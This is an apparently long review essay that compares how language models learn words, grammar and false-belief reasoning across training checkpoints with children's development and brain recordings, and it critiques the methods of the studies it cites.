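In *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) looked for a better way to score word learning. Chang and Bergen had measured surprisal only where a word occurs. Knowing the word "giraffe" also means knowing where it doesn't belong, so Ficarra and colleagues added scores for unsuitable contexts and for all contexts together. They computed each of the three scores in three ways: on contexts from real text, on contexts weighted by the model's own probabilities, and as a distance from a larger model's predictions. Some of the nine resulting scores never stabilized during training, which makes an age of acquisition hard to define. None produced an order that correlated strongly with children's, even though the models' training data included text chosen to resemble what children hear. The mismatch is therefore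 unlikely to be just a side effect of Chang and Bergen's cutoff.

### Models trained on what children hear

Some of the mismatch in the 2021 results must come from the training text, because "yum" is rare in books and Wikipedia. The checklist words' frequencies in that text correlated at only 0.78 with their frequencies in speech to children. The obvious remedy is to train models on that speech.

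Feng and colleagues used recordings from 20 families, whose parents also filled in the vocabulary checklist about every three months. They first predicted each word's age of acquisition from its frequency, concreteness and word class. Then they replaced frequency with the word's average surprisal in a trained model, which in theory carries more information because it takes context into account. They tried models trained on single families, a model trained on all 20, and models trained on 24.5 million words from the main archive of conversations with children. The models' probabilities correlate with children's learning, as the abstract reports, but none of the models predicted the ages better than frequency did. The correlation between surprisal and log frequency ranged from −0.42 to −0.56, so surprisal seems to have carried some of the same information with more noise.

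The Spanish study found the same limit with models fully trained on large collections of text. Portillo López measured surprisal with three models, both in a fixed sentence ("la mamá cogió el...", "mom picked up the...") and in real utterances to children. All six measures correlated with age of acquisition, at between 0.14 and 0.31, but once frequency and length were in the regression, none explained more than an additional 1.1% of the variance. Surprisal from one of the same models did predict how long 45 Chilean adults looked at words while reading, over and above frequency and length. A model can therefore capture something about how adults process words they know but help little in predicting when children learn them.

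Both studies used surprisal at the end of training, not the order in which the models learned words. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, tested the order directly. They started with a regression on frequency, concreteness and word class, then added the point at which a model learned each word. They compared the two versions by AIC, which falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra predictor, so lower is better. They had decided in advance that an improvement would have to lower AIC by more than 2, but it rose by 0.66.

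Feng and Frank also looked at individual children, using 65 checklists from 20 of them. A model trained on a child's own surroundings was slightly better at distinguishing the words that child said from those the child didn't. The gain was 0.023 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Word frequency alone gave a gain of 0.030, and after controlling for frequency, the model's advantage became a small disadvantage. These results weaken the case that models learn words as children do more than the 2021 results did, because the child and the model had much the same language to learn from.

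### Children speed up

Children and models also differ in how fast they learn. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) analysed repeated checklists from 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. The analysis gives each word a difficulty and each child an ability, and the logarithm of the odds that the child says the word is the ability minus the difficulty. Ability grows with age *t* as

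κ log(*t*)

plus terms that don't depend on age. If each hour of speech taught a child as much as the one before, κ would be 1, and a child 10% older would have odds 10% higher. The estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, a child 10% older has about 2.7 times the odds (1.1¹⁰·⁶). Put in terms of exposure, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from one trip to the zoo.

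Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and fitted S-shaped curves to the surprisal of each word. The equivalent of κ was near 1, which means that learning did not speed up. Since an ordinary training run goes through the same text several times, Frank also trained separate models on amounts of text ranging from half a million to 24 million words. Learning did not speed up across these models either.

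Part of the children's acceleration could come from getting better at talking, because a parent can only mark words the child says aloud. Memory and processing speed also improve in these years, and nothing similar happens to a network during training. Another possible cause is that children use the words and grammar they already know to work out new words. If that is the main cause, children have a way of learning words that these models lack, and a match in the order in which words are learned would not have revealed it.

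### Grammar: the 2023 comparison

Results for grammar at first looked much better. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 copies of a 12-layer GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, each from a different random start. Every 100 steps they ran 96 tests, nearly all of them sets of minimal pairs. By the end, all 48 models were above chance on 64 of the tests. For each model, they ranked these 64 tests by how soon the model reached 90% of its final accuracy on each one. The average correlation between the rankings of two models was 0.743. When they shuffled one ranking in each pair 1,000 times, they never got an average that high.

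The data on children came from a 2021 study by Naama Friedmann, Adriana Belletti and Luigi Rizzi of 54 Hebrew-speaking children between 18 months and just under six years. They recorded a sample of each child's speech at home, about 151 utterances on average, and noted which of 11 structures it contained. They proposed that the structures appear in three stages:

| Stage | Structures in children's speech | What Evanson and colleagues tested in the models |
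|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple sentences with a subject and a verb | Verb agreement in simple sentences |
| 2 | Most questions with words like "what" and "where", yes/no questions, adverbs moved to the front | Verb agreement in questions |
| 3 | Relative clauses, "why" questions, embedded sentences, topics moved to the front | Verb agreement across a relative clause |

Only one structure from each stage had a suitable counterpart among the 96 tests. Evanson and colleagues counted a structure as learned once a model's accuracy passed 55%. By that standard, 46 of the 48 models learned the three structures in the same order as children.

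They put the probability of this happening by chance at (1/6)⁴⁶, or about 10⁻³⁶, because three structures can be learned in six orders. That calculation treats the 46 models as independent, but they all had the same architecture and training text, and the order of the tests was largely the same across models. If the models were always going to learn the three structures in one fixed order, the chance that it would match the children's order is 1 in 6, however many models were trained.

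The comparison also measures different things in children and models. A child gets credit for using a relative clause once, even with the wrong verb form, while a model gets credit for choosing the right verb form, such as "is" over "are". A short sample can also make a rare structure seem to be learned late. If a child uses a relative clause in one utterance out of 100, a sample of 151 utterances will contain none about 22% of the time (0.99¹⁵¹). Sampling probably doesn't fully explain the stages, because Friedmann and Julia Reznick also reported a fixed order for related structures when they had children repeat sentences.

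#### Where a nearby noun misleads

In "The cat of the lady is hungry", both nouns are singular, so a model can choose "is" without knowing which is the subject. In "The cat of the ladies is hungry", a model that relies on the nearer noun would wrongly choose "are". Evanson and colleagues' most important check was to score the models only on misleading sentences like the second. The models never rose above chance on relative clauses, the hardest of the three structures, and only just reached chance on the sentences used for the second stage.

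A model can score well under these conditions by using a simple shortcut. It could choose a plural verb when most of the nouns before the verb are plural, choose a singular verb when most are singular, and guess when there is one of each. It would get all the easy sentences right and half of the misleading ones. If the two kinds are equally common, it would score 75%, far above the 55% that counted as learning the structure. The models in this study had therefore not learned the structure tested in the third stage. Evanson and colleagues say their models did learn the syntax of the first two stages, but that claim seems too strong for the second.

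A fully trained GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, trained on about 200 times as much text, got more than 75% of the misleading sentences right. The failure is therefore limited to small models with little training, and today's models are far larger than this GPT-2. But testing a model only after training cannot show whether it learned the three structures in the same order as the children.

The models' choice of verbs also produced a dip in accuracy that could be mistaken for a developmental stage. Early in training, accuracy on sentences with plural verbs rose sharply and later dropped, while accuracy on singular ones fell first and then recovered. A temporary preference for plural verb forms would explain both curves. The plural "walk" is also the form in "to walk" and "I walk", so it is more common than "walks". The small Pythia models that at first preferred "is" to "are" made the opposite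 error, probably also because the form they preferred is more common. In Evanson and colleagues' models, the preference disappeared for simple sentences but lasted throughout training for the other two structures.

#### How the threshold changes the order

In the ranking of all 64 tests, verb agreement in simple sentences was among the last things the models learned, while a test on long-distance questions, which should be much harder, was among the first. This may be because a test counted as learned once a model reached 90% of its final accuracy. If the final accuracy is 52%, the threshold is 46.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the model can reach it almost as soon as training starts, whereas a final accuracy of 95% puts the threshold at 85.5%.

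This choice made a large difference in a later study of much larger models. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 small tasks such as copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word and doing arithmetic. When they counted a task as learned at 80% accuracy, the correlation between the orders in which any two models learned the tasks was between 0.64 and 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. When they used 80% of each model's own best score instead, the mean fell to 0.50, and the correlation for one pair of models was only 0.08.

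A fixed threshold makes more sense because it holds every model to the same standard. But Liu and colleagues put all the tasks that a model never learned together at the end of its order. Two models that fail at the same hard tasks will match on that part of the order, which probably raises the correlation.

### Does the order come from the learner or from the material?

Liu and colleagues also built tasks out of simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both the "-ing" form and capital letters. In 54 of 76 cases, a model learned the combined task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it learned the combined task before one part, and in three before both. Most of this order follows from the tasks themselves. Any learner that solves the combined task by doing the two steps in turn must master the steps first, whether it is a transformer, a child or a handwritten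 program.

Frequency can impose an order in the same way. In Chang and Bergen's results, it explained at least 91% of the variance in age of acquisition for both the LSTMs and the transformers. The correlation between the two sets of ages must therefore be at least 2 × 0.91 − 1 = 0.82. LSTMs and transformers process sentences quite differently, but they learned words in a very similar order because they were trained on the same text. A shared learning order therefore does not imply a shared mechanism.

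For grammar, nobody has yet separated the effects of frequency and complexity. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that their three structures differ in both. Simple sentences are more common than sentences with a nested clause, and easier to build. Either difference would lead most learners to the order that the children and the models shared. Evanson and colleagues suggest that learners may have to follow a hierarchy inherent in language, in which case the match is better evidence about language than about the learners.

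The problem is worse when a learner can pass the tests without any grammar. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues compared BabyBERTa, the small transformer trained on speech to children, with programs that only count sequences of up to five words or five parts of speech in the same data. At least one counting program did better than BabyBERTa on 11 of the 23 tests in Zorro, a collection that Evanson and colleagues drew on. BabyBERTa still had the higher average, 79% against 63% for the program that counted words, so counting doesn't fully explain its performance. But if a learner can do well on about half the tests by recognizing short, familiar sequences, the order in which a model passes them will partly reflect how common those sequences are.

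*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed models trained on at most 100 million words. On BLiMP, the standard collection of English minimal pairs, the best models scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. An individual adult scores about 90%. On harder tests of the structures that linguists argue about most, a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65%, and it was barely above chance at forming questions.

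The review also found that training models on speech to children made no consistent difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of such speech and on the same amount of Wikipedia scored the same on BLiMP, while another study found an advantage for childlike text. Bazin and colleagues conclude that models and children are computationally distinct, reasoning that a good model of a child should respond to the kind of language children get. I find this argument weaker than the scores because, as Bazin and colleagues mention, some children, such as those of the Tsimane people in Bolivia, hear very little speech directed at them. The kind of speech may therefore matter less to children than the argument assumes. Final scores are also weak evidence of the order in which a model learned anything.

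Words have proved more informative than grammar here because the order in which children learn words sometimes differs from the order of their frequency. Children learn "if" late although it is very common in the speech they hear, whereas the models learn common words first. A good test for grammar would use a similar mismatch. Friedmann and colleagues placed "why" questions in their third stage, along with relative clauses, but put most other questions in the second. On the surface, "Why did he leave?" and "When did he leave?" are almost identical. A researcher could train a model on text in which the two kinds of question are equally common and check whether it still learns "why" questions later. Frequency and sentence length would not explain such a delay.

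## Comparing the order in which concepts and reasoning about beliefs appear

Most three-year-olds give the same wrong answer when asked what a person with outdated information will do, and most children have stopped giving it by about age five. Researchers can therefore examine a model's checkpoints for this error as well as for the order in which abilities appear.

### The false belief task

In 1983, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy called Maxi, who leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. The children then had to point to where Maxi would look for the chocolate. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the children aged three to four pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of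 those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Children who fail usually point to the green cupboard, where the chocolate is.

To pass, a child has to distinguish what Maxi believes from what is true. Psychologists treat this as one part of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people know, think and want. A fair test also needs a version in which Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate. A child who always pointed to the original cupboard would pass the false-belief version without considering what Maxi knows, but would fail the version in which he sees the move.

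The age at which children pass false-belief tests depends on the test. Some researchers argue that infants under two can pass if the task needs little language, while others accept only verbal tests. Verbal tests are the closest comparison for language models, which work with text. Children who have mastered sentences such as "Maxi thinks that..." tend to do better on these tests. On a developmental account, grammar should therefore come first, then the facts of a scene, then beliefs about it.

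### When models begin to pass

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) looked for this ability in checkpoints of Pythia and of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. They used 192 short passages from an earlier study. In one, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while David is out or while he watches. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The model passes if it gives the right location a higher probability than the wrong one.

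Each of the twelve stories has sixteen versions, which vary in whether David sees the move, how the passage ends, and which location the text mentions first and last. Because the order of mention varies, a model cannot pass by always naming the location mentioned last.

The Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, and the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters stayed at chance. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters rose above chance, and only late in the main phase of pretraining. Rivière and colleagues conclude that success needs both a large model and a lot of text, since the Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens and the OLMo 2 models on 4 to 5 trillion.

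Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tracked OLMo 2 during training. The 7-billion-parameter model passed 80% of grammatical minimal pairs within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on false beliefs. (The percentages in the study's main text imply a wider gap, but the order is the same.) Pythia's training ends at almost exactly 300 billion tokens, so its larger models may have failed only because their training stopped too early.

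Grammar therefore came well before reasoning about beliefs, as it does in children. But the model needed about 230 billion words, or 23,000 times the roughly 10 million that a preschool child has heard.

Fully trained open models do worse than adults on these passages. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 of them with 613 people. Only 14 models reliably changed their answers according to what the character had seen. The best model scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Some large commercial models have matched adults on tests of this kind, but researchers can't retrace their training.

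### Facts before beliefs

Working out where David thinks the wine is requires keeping track of where it was. Rivière and colleagues therefore added four questions about the facts of each story: where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, who put it in its first location, and who moved it. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model generally improved on these questions before it improved on questions about beliefs, and it reached higher accuracy on the factual ones.

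This is the order a developmental account predicts, but only part of the evidence for it is convincing. On the two questions about people, the model favoured Marta throughout pretraining. It did well on who moved the wine and badly on who first put it in the garage. A model that always answered "Marta" would show the same pattern, so the success on who moved the wine shows little. The questions about locations are better evidence, but their wording followed the passages closely, so the model could have answered some by repeating a phrase from the story. Rivière and colleagues got similar results with more neutral wording, but they tested it only on the final checkpoint.

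The failure to name David also makes it likely that the model reached its answers about his beliefs differently than a person would. A person would infer that David expects to find the wine in the garage because he put it there and did not see it being moved. The model could often say where David would expect the wine, but could not identify him as the person who had put it there.

### What the word "thinks" does

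OLMo 2's answers depend heavily on which of the two endings is used, although the ending should make no difference because David will look wherever he thinks the wine is. The table shows the share of answers that name the original location (the garage in David's story) at the end of pretraining, calculated from the accuracies that Kouwenhoven and colleagues report. The correct share is 100% if David missed the move and 0% if he watched it.

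| Parameters | Missed, "goes to get" | Missed, "thinks" | Watched, "goes to get" | Watched, "thinks" | Average effect of missing the move | Average effect of "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 23% | 25% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 0% | 31% | 15 points | 42 points |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 10% | 81% | 28 points | 55 points |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 25% | 65% | 46 points | 27 points |

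In the 13-billion-parameter model, replacing "goes to get" with "thinks" shifts the model's answer about twice as much as changing what David saw. The model usually completes "David thinks the wine is in the" with "garage", even when David has just watched Marta put the wine in the fridge.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that larger models get better at false beliefs and worse at true ones. I read the same numbers a little more favourably, because what David saw affects the models' answers more with each increase in size, and in the largest model it affects them more than the verb does. People's accuracy of 82.7% implies a corresponding effect of about 65 percentage points.

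A speaker who is sure that the wine is in the fridge would normally say "David knows", so "David thinks" hints that he may be wrong. Trott and colleagues found that adults are also more likely to choose the original location after "thinks", and that the size of this effect in people falls in the middle of the range for the 41 models. What the character saw, however, had a larger effect on people than on any of the models. The models' error therefore resembles a human tendency, but in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models the verb affects the answer more than the character's belief does.

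Marta provides a harder test because she moved the wine herself and so always knows where it is. When Rivière and colleagues replaced David's name with hers in the last sentence, the 13-billion-parameter model still favoured the garage, the wrong location, after "Marta thinks". It was also more likely to name the garage when David had missed the move, although what he knows doesn't affect what she knows. In their regression, "thinks" multiplied the odds of the wrong location by about nine, and David's ignorance multiplied them by about two and a half. The effect of David's ignorance seems to me stronger evidence against a humanlike procedure than the effect of "thinks", because it suggests that the model registers that somebody in the story is mistaken without reliably connecting the mistake to that person. However, Rivière and colleagues did not ask people about Marta, so nobody knows how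 often adults would make this mistake.

### The late drop on easy questions and what post-training changed

Near the end of the main phase of pretraining, the 13-billion-parameter model suddenly got worse at some of the easiest questions, those in which David watches the move and the passage ends with "thinks". At about the same time, it suddenly got better at the hardest ones, in which he misses the move and "goes to get" the wine.

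A general preference for "garage" could explain both changes, just as a preference for plural verbs could explain the opposite curves in grammar. A researcher who plotted only the hard questions would report that the model had begun to understand false beliefs, when it might only have come to prefer the original location.

That preference can't be the whole explanation, because one group of answers changed in the opposite direction. When David watched the move and "goes to get" the wine, the model named the garage 22% of the time on average across the pretraining checkpoints that Rivière and colleagues sampled. At the end of training, it did so only 10% of the time, according to figures from Kouwenhoven and colleagues. The two studies score words slightly differently, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model learned something about what characters know while also coming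 to rely too heavily on "thinks".

The drop resembles the first part of a child's U-shaped curve, with the model overextending the pattern that "thinks" often signals a mistake. But the model's accuracy did not recover. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and preference training, which teaches it to favour the better of two answers, left the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy after "thinks" almost unchanged. They improved its performance on the hardest questions, however.

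Across 17 models, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that training to follow instructions raised accuracy overall and made answers depend somewhat less on the verb. Training for step-by-step reasoning also raised average accuracy but made answers depend more on the verb. Their test measures the probability of the next word, so reasoning models can't reason before answering and may perform better in normal use. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, post-training lowered accuracy on stories in which the character knows the truth.

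They also tested whether the verb "thinks" causes the errors. In a post-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter model, they measured the difference in internal activations between the two endings and added it to passages without "thinks". The model then named the original location more often, which made it more accurate when David had missed the move but less accurate when he had watched it.

### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

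A model may pass the false belief task without using anything specific to minds. Like a belief, a photograph of a food truck goes out of date when the truck moves. In Python, a copy of a list keeps its old values when the original changes, while a second name for the same list gives the new values. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, tested whether a fully trained model handles all three cases with the same parts.

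The researchers studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each of the 1,920 heads in a 14-billion-parameter model, they recorded the head's output while the model processed a story with an outdated belief, inserted that output while the model processed a matching story with an up-to-date belief, and measured how far the answer moved. This gave a profile of how much each head affected the answer. The profile for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the one for photographs and 0.90 with the one for code.

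In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Many researchers think it is specialised for thinking about minds, although others dispute this. If it is, the model and people solve the task differently. Sahin and colleagues add that other heads they did not identify could still be specific to beliefs.

The tests covered only finished, post-trained models. If the same heads handle both outdated photographs and outdated beliefs, a model should start to handle the two at about the same point in training. OLMo 2's checkpoints would make this easy to test.

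### Number, categories and abstract reasoning

An earlier attempt to compare training with child development covered much more of the mind. Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, ran four kinds of test on 1,232 Pythia checkpoints:

| Ability | Human pattern or test | How they measured it in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Number | People take longer to say which number is larger when the two are close | Are the internal representations of close numbers more similar? |
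| Language | Grammatical minimal pairs | Which sentence is more probable? |
| Categories | People name a pigeon as a bird more readily than an ostrich | Does the model rank members of a category as people do? |
| Abstract reasoning | Raven's matrices, a puzzle about patterns in a grid | Does it prefer the right answer, with shapes turned into numbers? |

Most of the improvement came between 100 million and 20 billion tokens. Language developed from about 250 million to 7 billion tokens, and abstract reasoning from about 1 to 20 billion. Shah and colleagues call this weakly consistent with how children develop, since children learn most of their language before school while their reasoning improves into adolescence. I would call it very weak evidence, because two abilities can appear in only two orders and the two periods overlap.

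They also suggest that training before this period gives a model something like what a child is born with. That comparison seems doubtful, because 250 million tokens is roughly 190 million words, nearly twice what a twelve-year-old has heard.

The number and category results are hard to interpret as development. "Eight" and "nine" appear in similar sentences, so their representations could become similar even if the model never compares two quantities. The category rankings correlated only modestly with people's, at 0.21 in the smallest Pythia model and 0.29 in the largest. Both measures also became unstable later in training.

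Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential*, warn that such trajectories could be artifacts of the order of the training text. Agreement between Pythia models of different sizes does not rule this out, because they were all trained on text in the same order. Shah and Varma also discuss the benchmark that Wang, Yuan and colleagues built for *CogLM*, which has 1,220 questions about ten abilities and is based on Jean Piaget's theory of childhood stages. It put models such as GPT-4o at the level of a 20-year-old. A developmental comparison needs to show mismatches between abilities, and a single age hides them.

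### Comparing a model's answers with children's answers

None of the studies of checkpoints described so far used answers from children. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2024) did so in *DevBench*, a set of seven tests for models that learn from images paired with text. In the vocabulary test, participants aged three to adulthood heard a word such as "swordfish" and chose one of four pictures. Tan and colleagues compared the shares of people who chose each picture (*h*) with a model's probabilities (*m*), using

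*D* = Σ *h* ln(*h*/*m*)

where 0 means a perfect match. Suppose 60% of children choose the swordfish, 30% another fish, and 5% each of the remaining pictures. A model that also gives the swordfish 60% but splits the rest evenly has the same accuracy as the children, yet *D* is about 0.15 because its errors are different.

When this measure was applied to 32 checkpoints of the model OpenCLIP, early checkpoints came closest to young children on vocabulary, and later ones came closest to older children and adults. This is one of the better matches in the literature because it is based on children's actual choices at several ages. However, early checkpoints and young children both make many errors, so some of the match would appear even if they made different errors.

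Other tests in the set gave less support. The model's judgments of which objects are similar became less like adults' judgments as training continued. On a test of where infants look, agreement between the untrained network and infants was 0.246, almost as high as agreement between two halves of the infant group (0.251). The trained models scored between −0.10 and 0.14. Because an untrained network with random weights scored so close to the infants' own agreement, this test can't show that a model develops like an infant.

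*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) extends the comparison with data from more than 1,500 children in three languages and tests that include mathematics, reasoning and social understanding. The tasks that were hard for children were broadly the same ones that were hard for larger models. Within each task, the difficulty of individual questions for children matched their difficulty for any model only modestly at best, and the similarity between the models' wrong answers and the children's varied from model to model. Comparing only whole tasks would have made the larger models look considerably more childlike than they are.

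Children's raw accuracy can also be a poor measure of their ability, because the vocabulary test in this collection gives harder questions to children who do well. A ten-year-old and a five-year-old may therefore have similar raw accuracy. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) used each child's estimated ability to calculate how the child would have done on all 159 questions, and compared models with those figures.

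### Testing each stage for fragility

Models often acquire abilities in the same order as children but make different errors. Small models matched children's order in learning grammar but failed on sentences with a misleading noun, and a similar mismatch appears in reasoning about beliefs. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* points out that a model can fit human data well overall and still fail on the contrasts that the experiment was designed to test. Each apparent stage therefore needs its own controls at the checkpoints where it emerges.

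A third location would be a useful control in the false-belief stories. With only a garage and a fridge, a model can pass by learning that "thinks" means "not where the wine really is", because that leaves only the garage. If the story also mentions an empty cellar, this shortcut leaves two possibilities, and only a model that keeps track of where David last saw the wine will prefer the garage. Replacing "thinks" with "knows" in the stories where he watched the move would test the verb's effect more directly. If the hint of doubt in "thinks" causes the errors, most of them should disappear with "knows".

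Researchers should also test people on the altered stories, because without human answers to the same stories, they can't tell whether a model's fragility distinguishes it from people. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on stories chosen because they were difficult for models, but they also note that adults sometimes fail on altered versions of the task.

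## Comparing training checkpoints with brain recordings

Besides studying models' answers, researchers have compared what happens inside a model with what happens inside a brain. Most of these comparisons use an encoding score, which measures how well a model's activations predict recorded brain activity. Some researchers have tracked this score across training checkpoints, and one team has recorded children's brain activity.

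### How an encoding score works

A person listens to an audiobook in a brain scanner, and a model processes the same text. For each moment of the story, the researcher has a row of numbers from one layer of the model and a row of numbers from the brain. Stacked up, these rows form two matrices, *X* for the model and *Y* for the brain. A method called ridge regression then finds the weights *W* that minimise

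‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. With a single activation *x* and a single brain measurement *y*, the solution is *w* = Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + λ), so a larger λ pulls the weight towards zero. The penalty matters because a model can have more activations than there are brain images to fit. One layer of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 has 4,096 activations, while a 94-minute audiobook with a brain image every two seconds gives about 2,800 images. Without a penalty, the regression could reproduce every recorded value, including the noise, and fail to predict new recordings.

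The researcher therefore fits the weights on most of the recording and tests them on the rest. The encoding score is the correlation between prediction and recording on that held-out part:

*R* = corr(*X*_test *w*, *y*_test)

A score of 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. Brain recordings are noisy, so even good scores are low. Some researchers divide the score by a ceiling, which they estimate by testing how well they can predict one person's brain recordings from other people's.

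A high score shows that a weighted sum of the model's activations carries information about the brain's response, but not how either system produced that information. For example, if a patch of cortex responds more strongly to rare words, a printed list of word frequencies will predict its activity, even though the list does no processing. The score also depends very little on which unit does what, because the regression can mix activations in any way. If the weights *W* work for *X*, then for any invertible matrix *A*, the weights *A*⁻¹*W* give the same predictions from the scrambled activations *XA*. The regression's penalty makes this only approximately true.

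A model's brain-similarity score also depends on which data the researcher holds out. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used one set of recordings of people reading passages on 24 topics. Holding out whole topics instead of random sentences halved the raw scores of trained models. Even under this stricter test, networks with random weights scored about half as much as trained ones. The researchers traced this mainly to the way the networks combine each word with the words before it, which they do even before training. A learning curve for brain similarity therefore starts well above zero.

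### A vision model and the adult cortex

The most detailed study of how such scores develop is about vision. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3, a network that learns from images without labels, and compared them with two sets of brain recordings. In the first set, eight people had each looked at 10,000 photographs during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates activity precisely but blurs it over several seconds. In the second, four other people had looked at 22,500 images during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which locates activity less precisely but tracks it over milliseconds.

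In the largest version, with 7 billion parameters, the average fMRI score rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after. The best-predicted point in the brain reached 0.45, or about 20% of the variance. The model's early layers best predicted areas near V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and its deeper layers tended to predict areas further away. Layer depth correlated only loosely with distance from V1, at 0.38. It correlated much more closely with the timing of brain responses, at 0.96, with early layers matching the first responses and deep layers the later ones. In the untrained network, both correlations were negative.

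To compare how quickly different areas came to match, Raugel and colleagues used the half-time, the point in training at which a score reaches half its final value. The average score got there about 2% of the way through, after some 800 million images. At three glances a second for twelve hours a day, a person would need about 17 years to take in that many, though successive glances mostly show the same scene. Visual areas such as V1 had the shortest half-times and prefrontal areas the longest:

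| Property of a brain area | Correlation with half-time |
|---|---|
| Distance from V1 | 0.91 |
| Growth in surface area between infancy and adulthood | 0.88 |
| Thickness of the cortex | 0.77 |
| Slowness of its activity | 0.71 |
| Amount of myelin, the insulation that speeds up signals | −0.85 |

The areas the model matched last are therefore the ones that grow most after birth. Raugel and colleagues suggest that the model's training may reproduce part of the order in which the cortex matures. But the study included only adults, as they acknowledge. The growth figures come from a separate atlas comparing infant and adult anatomy, and they don't measure what any area represents during childhood. Areas far from V1 also respond to more abstract properties of a scene. Any learner that builds complex features out of simple ones would match those areas late, whether or not children develop in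 the same order.

The table also contains fewer independent results than it appears to. If half-time correlates with growth at 0.88 and with myelin at −0.85 across the same areas, then growth and myelin must correlate with each other at −0.50 or more strongly. All five properties change gradually from the back of the brain towards the front, so they may largely reflect a single gradient. The sample is also small, since a correlation of 0.71 with the reported p-value of 0.022 implies about ten areas.

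Half-times also ignore where scores start, as do the thresholds based on final accuracy in the 2023 study of GPT-2 and children's grammar. The average score was already a third of its final value before training began, and an area that started at half its final value would have a half-time of zero. Measuring the time to reach half of the rise from the untrained score would avoid this problem, and would show whether V1's score rises earlier than other areas' scores or only starts closer to its final value.

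The same study provides firmer evidence about what causes the match. Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of a 300-million-parameter version on 10 million images each, using ordinary photographs, satellite pictures or microscope images of cells. This is controlled rearing, since only the kind of image differed. All three kinds raised the scores, but photographs raised them most, both in V1 and in prefrontal cortex. Larger models also scored higher, but the score rose only from 0.096 at 21 million parameters to 0.107 at 1.1 billion. Training on scenes that humans see therefore accounts for part of the similarity, and some of it comes from regularities that photographs share with satellite and cell images.

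### Recordings from children

Small children are hard to scan because they move. Linnea Evanson, who led the 2023 grammar study, worked with a Paris hospital where surgeons had implanted electrodes in patients to find the source of their epilepsy. *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain* (Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 7,427 electrodes in 46 patients aged 2 to 46, who listened to *The Little Prince* in French for 40 minutes on average.

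The researchers began with simple descriptions of the speech, using phonetic features for how a speaker produces each sound and word features for how common each word is and its part of speech. In the superior temporal gyrus, a strip of cortex near the ear that is central to hearing speech, these features together gave an encoding score of 0.053 in children aged two to five, 0.129 in those aged six to eleven and 0.116 in older patients.

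They then reversed the regression and predicted the features from the brain activity, which neuroscientists call decoding. Phonetic features were about as easy to decode in the youngest group as in the others, but word features were harder. Next they put two AI models in place of the hand-written features: wav2vec 2.0, which learns from recorded speech, and Llama 3.1, which learns from text. For each model, they compared the trained network with a copy that had random weights. These are the p-values for the differences between age groups:

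| What the researchers compared | 2–5 and 6–11 | 2–5 and 12+ | 6–11 and 12+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding of phonetic features | 0.128 | 0.387 | 0.643 |
| Decoding of word features | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.569 |
| Decoding of trained wav2vec 2.0 | 0.060 | 0.234 | 0.722 |
| Decoding of trained Llama 3.1 | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.569 |
| Improvement from training Llama 3.1 | 0.021 | 0.041 | not given |

The last row shows that training improved Llama's match with the brain more in the two older groups than in the youngest. From this, Evanson and colleagues draw their main conclusion, that the model acquires representations detectable only in older brains.

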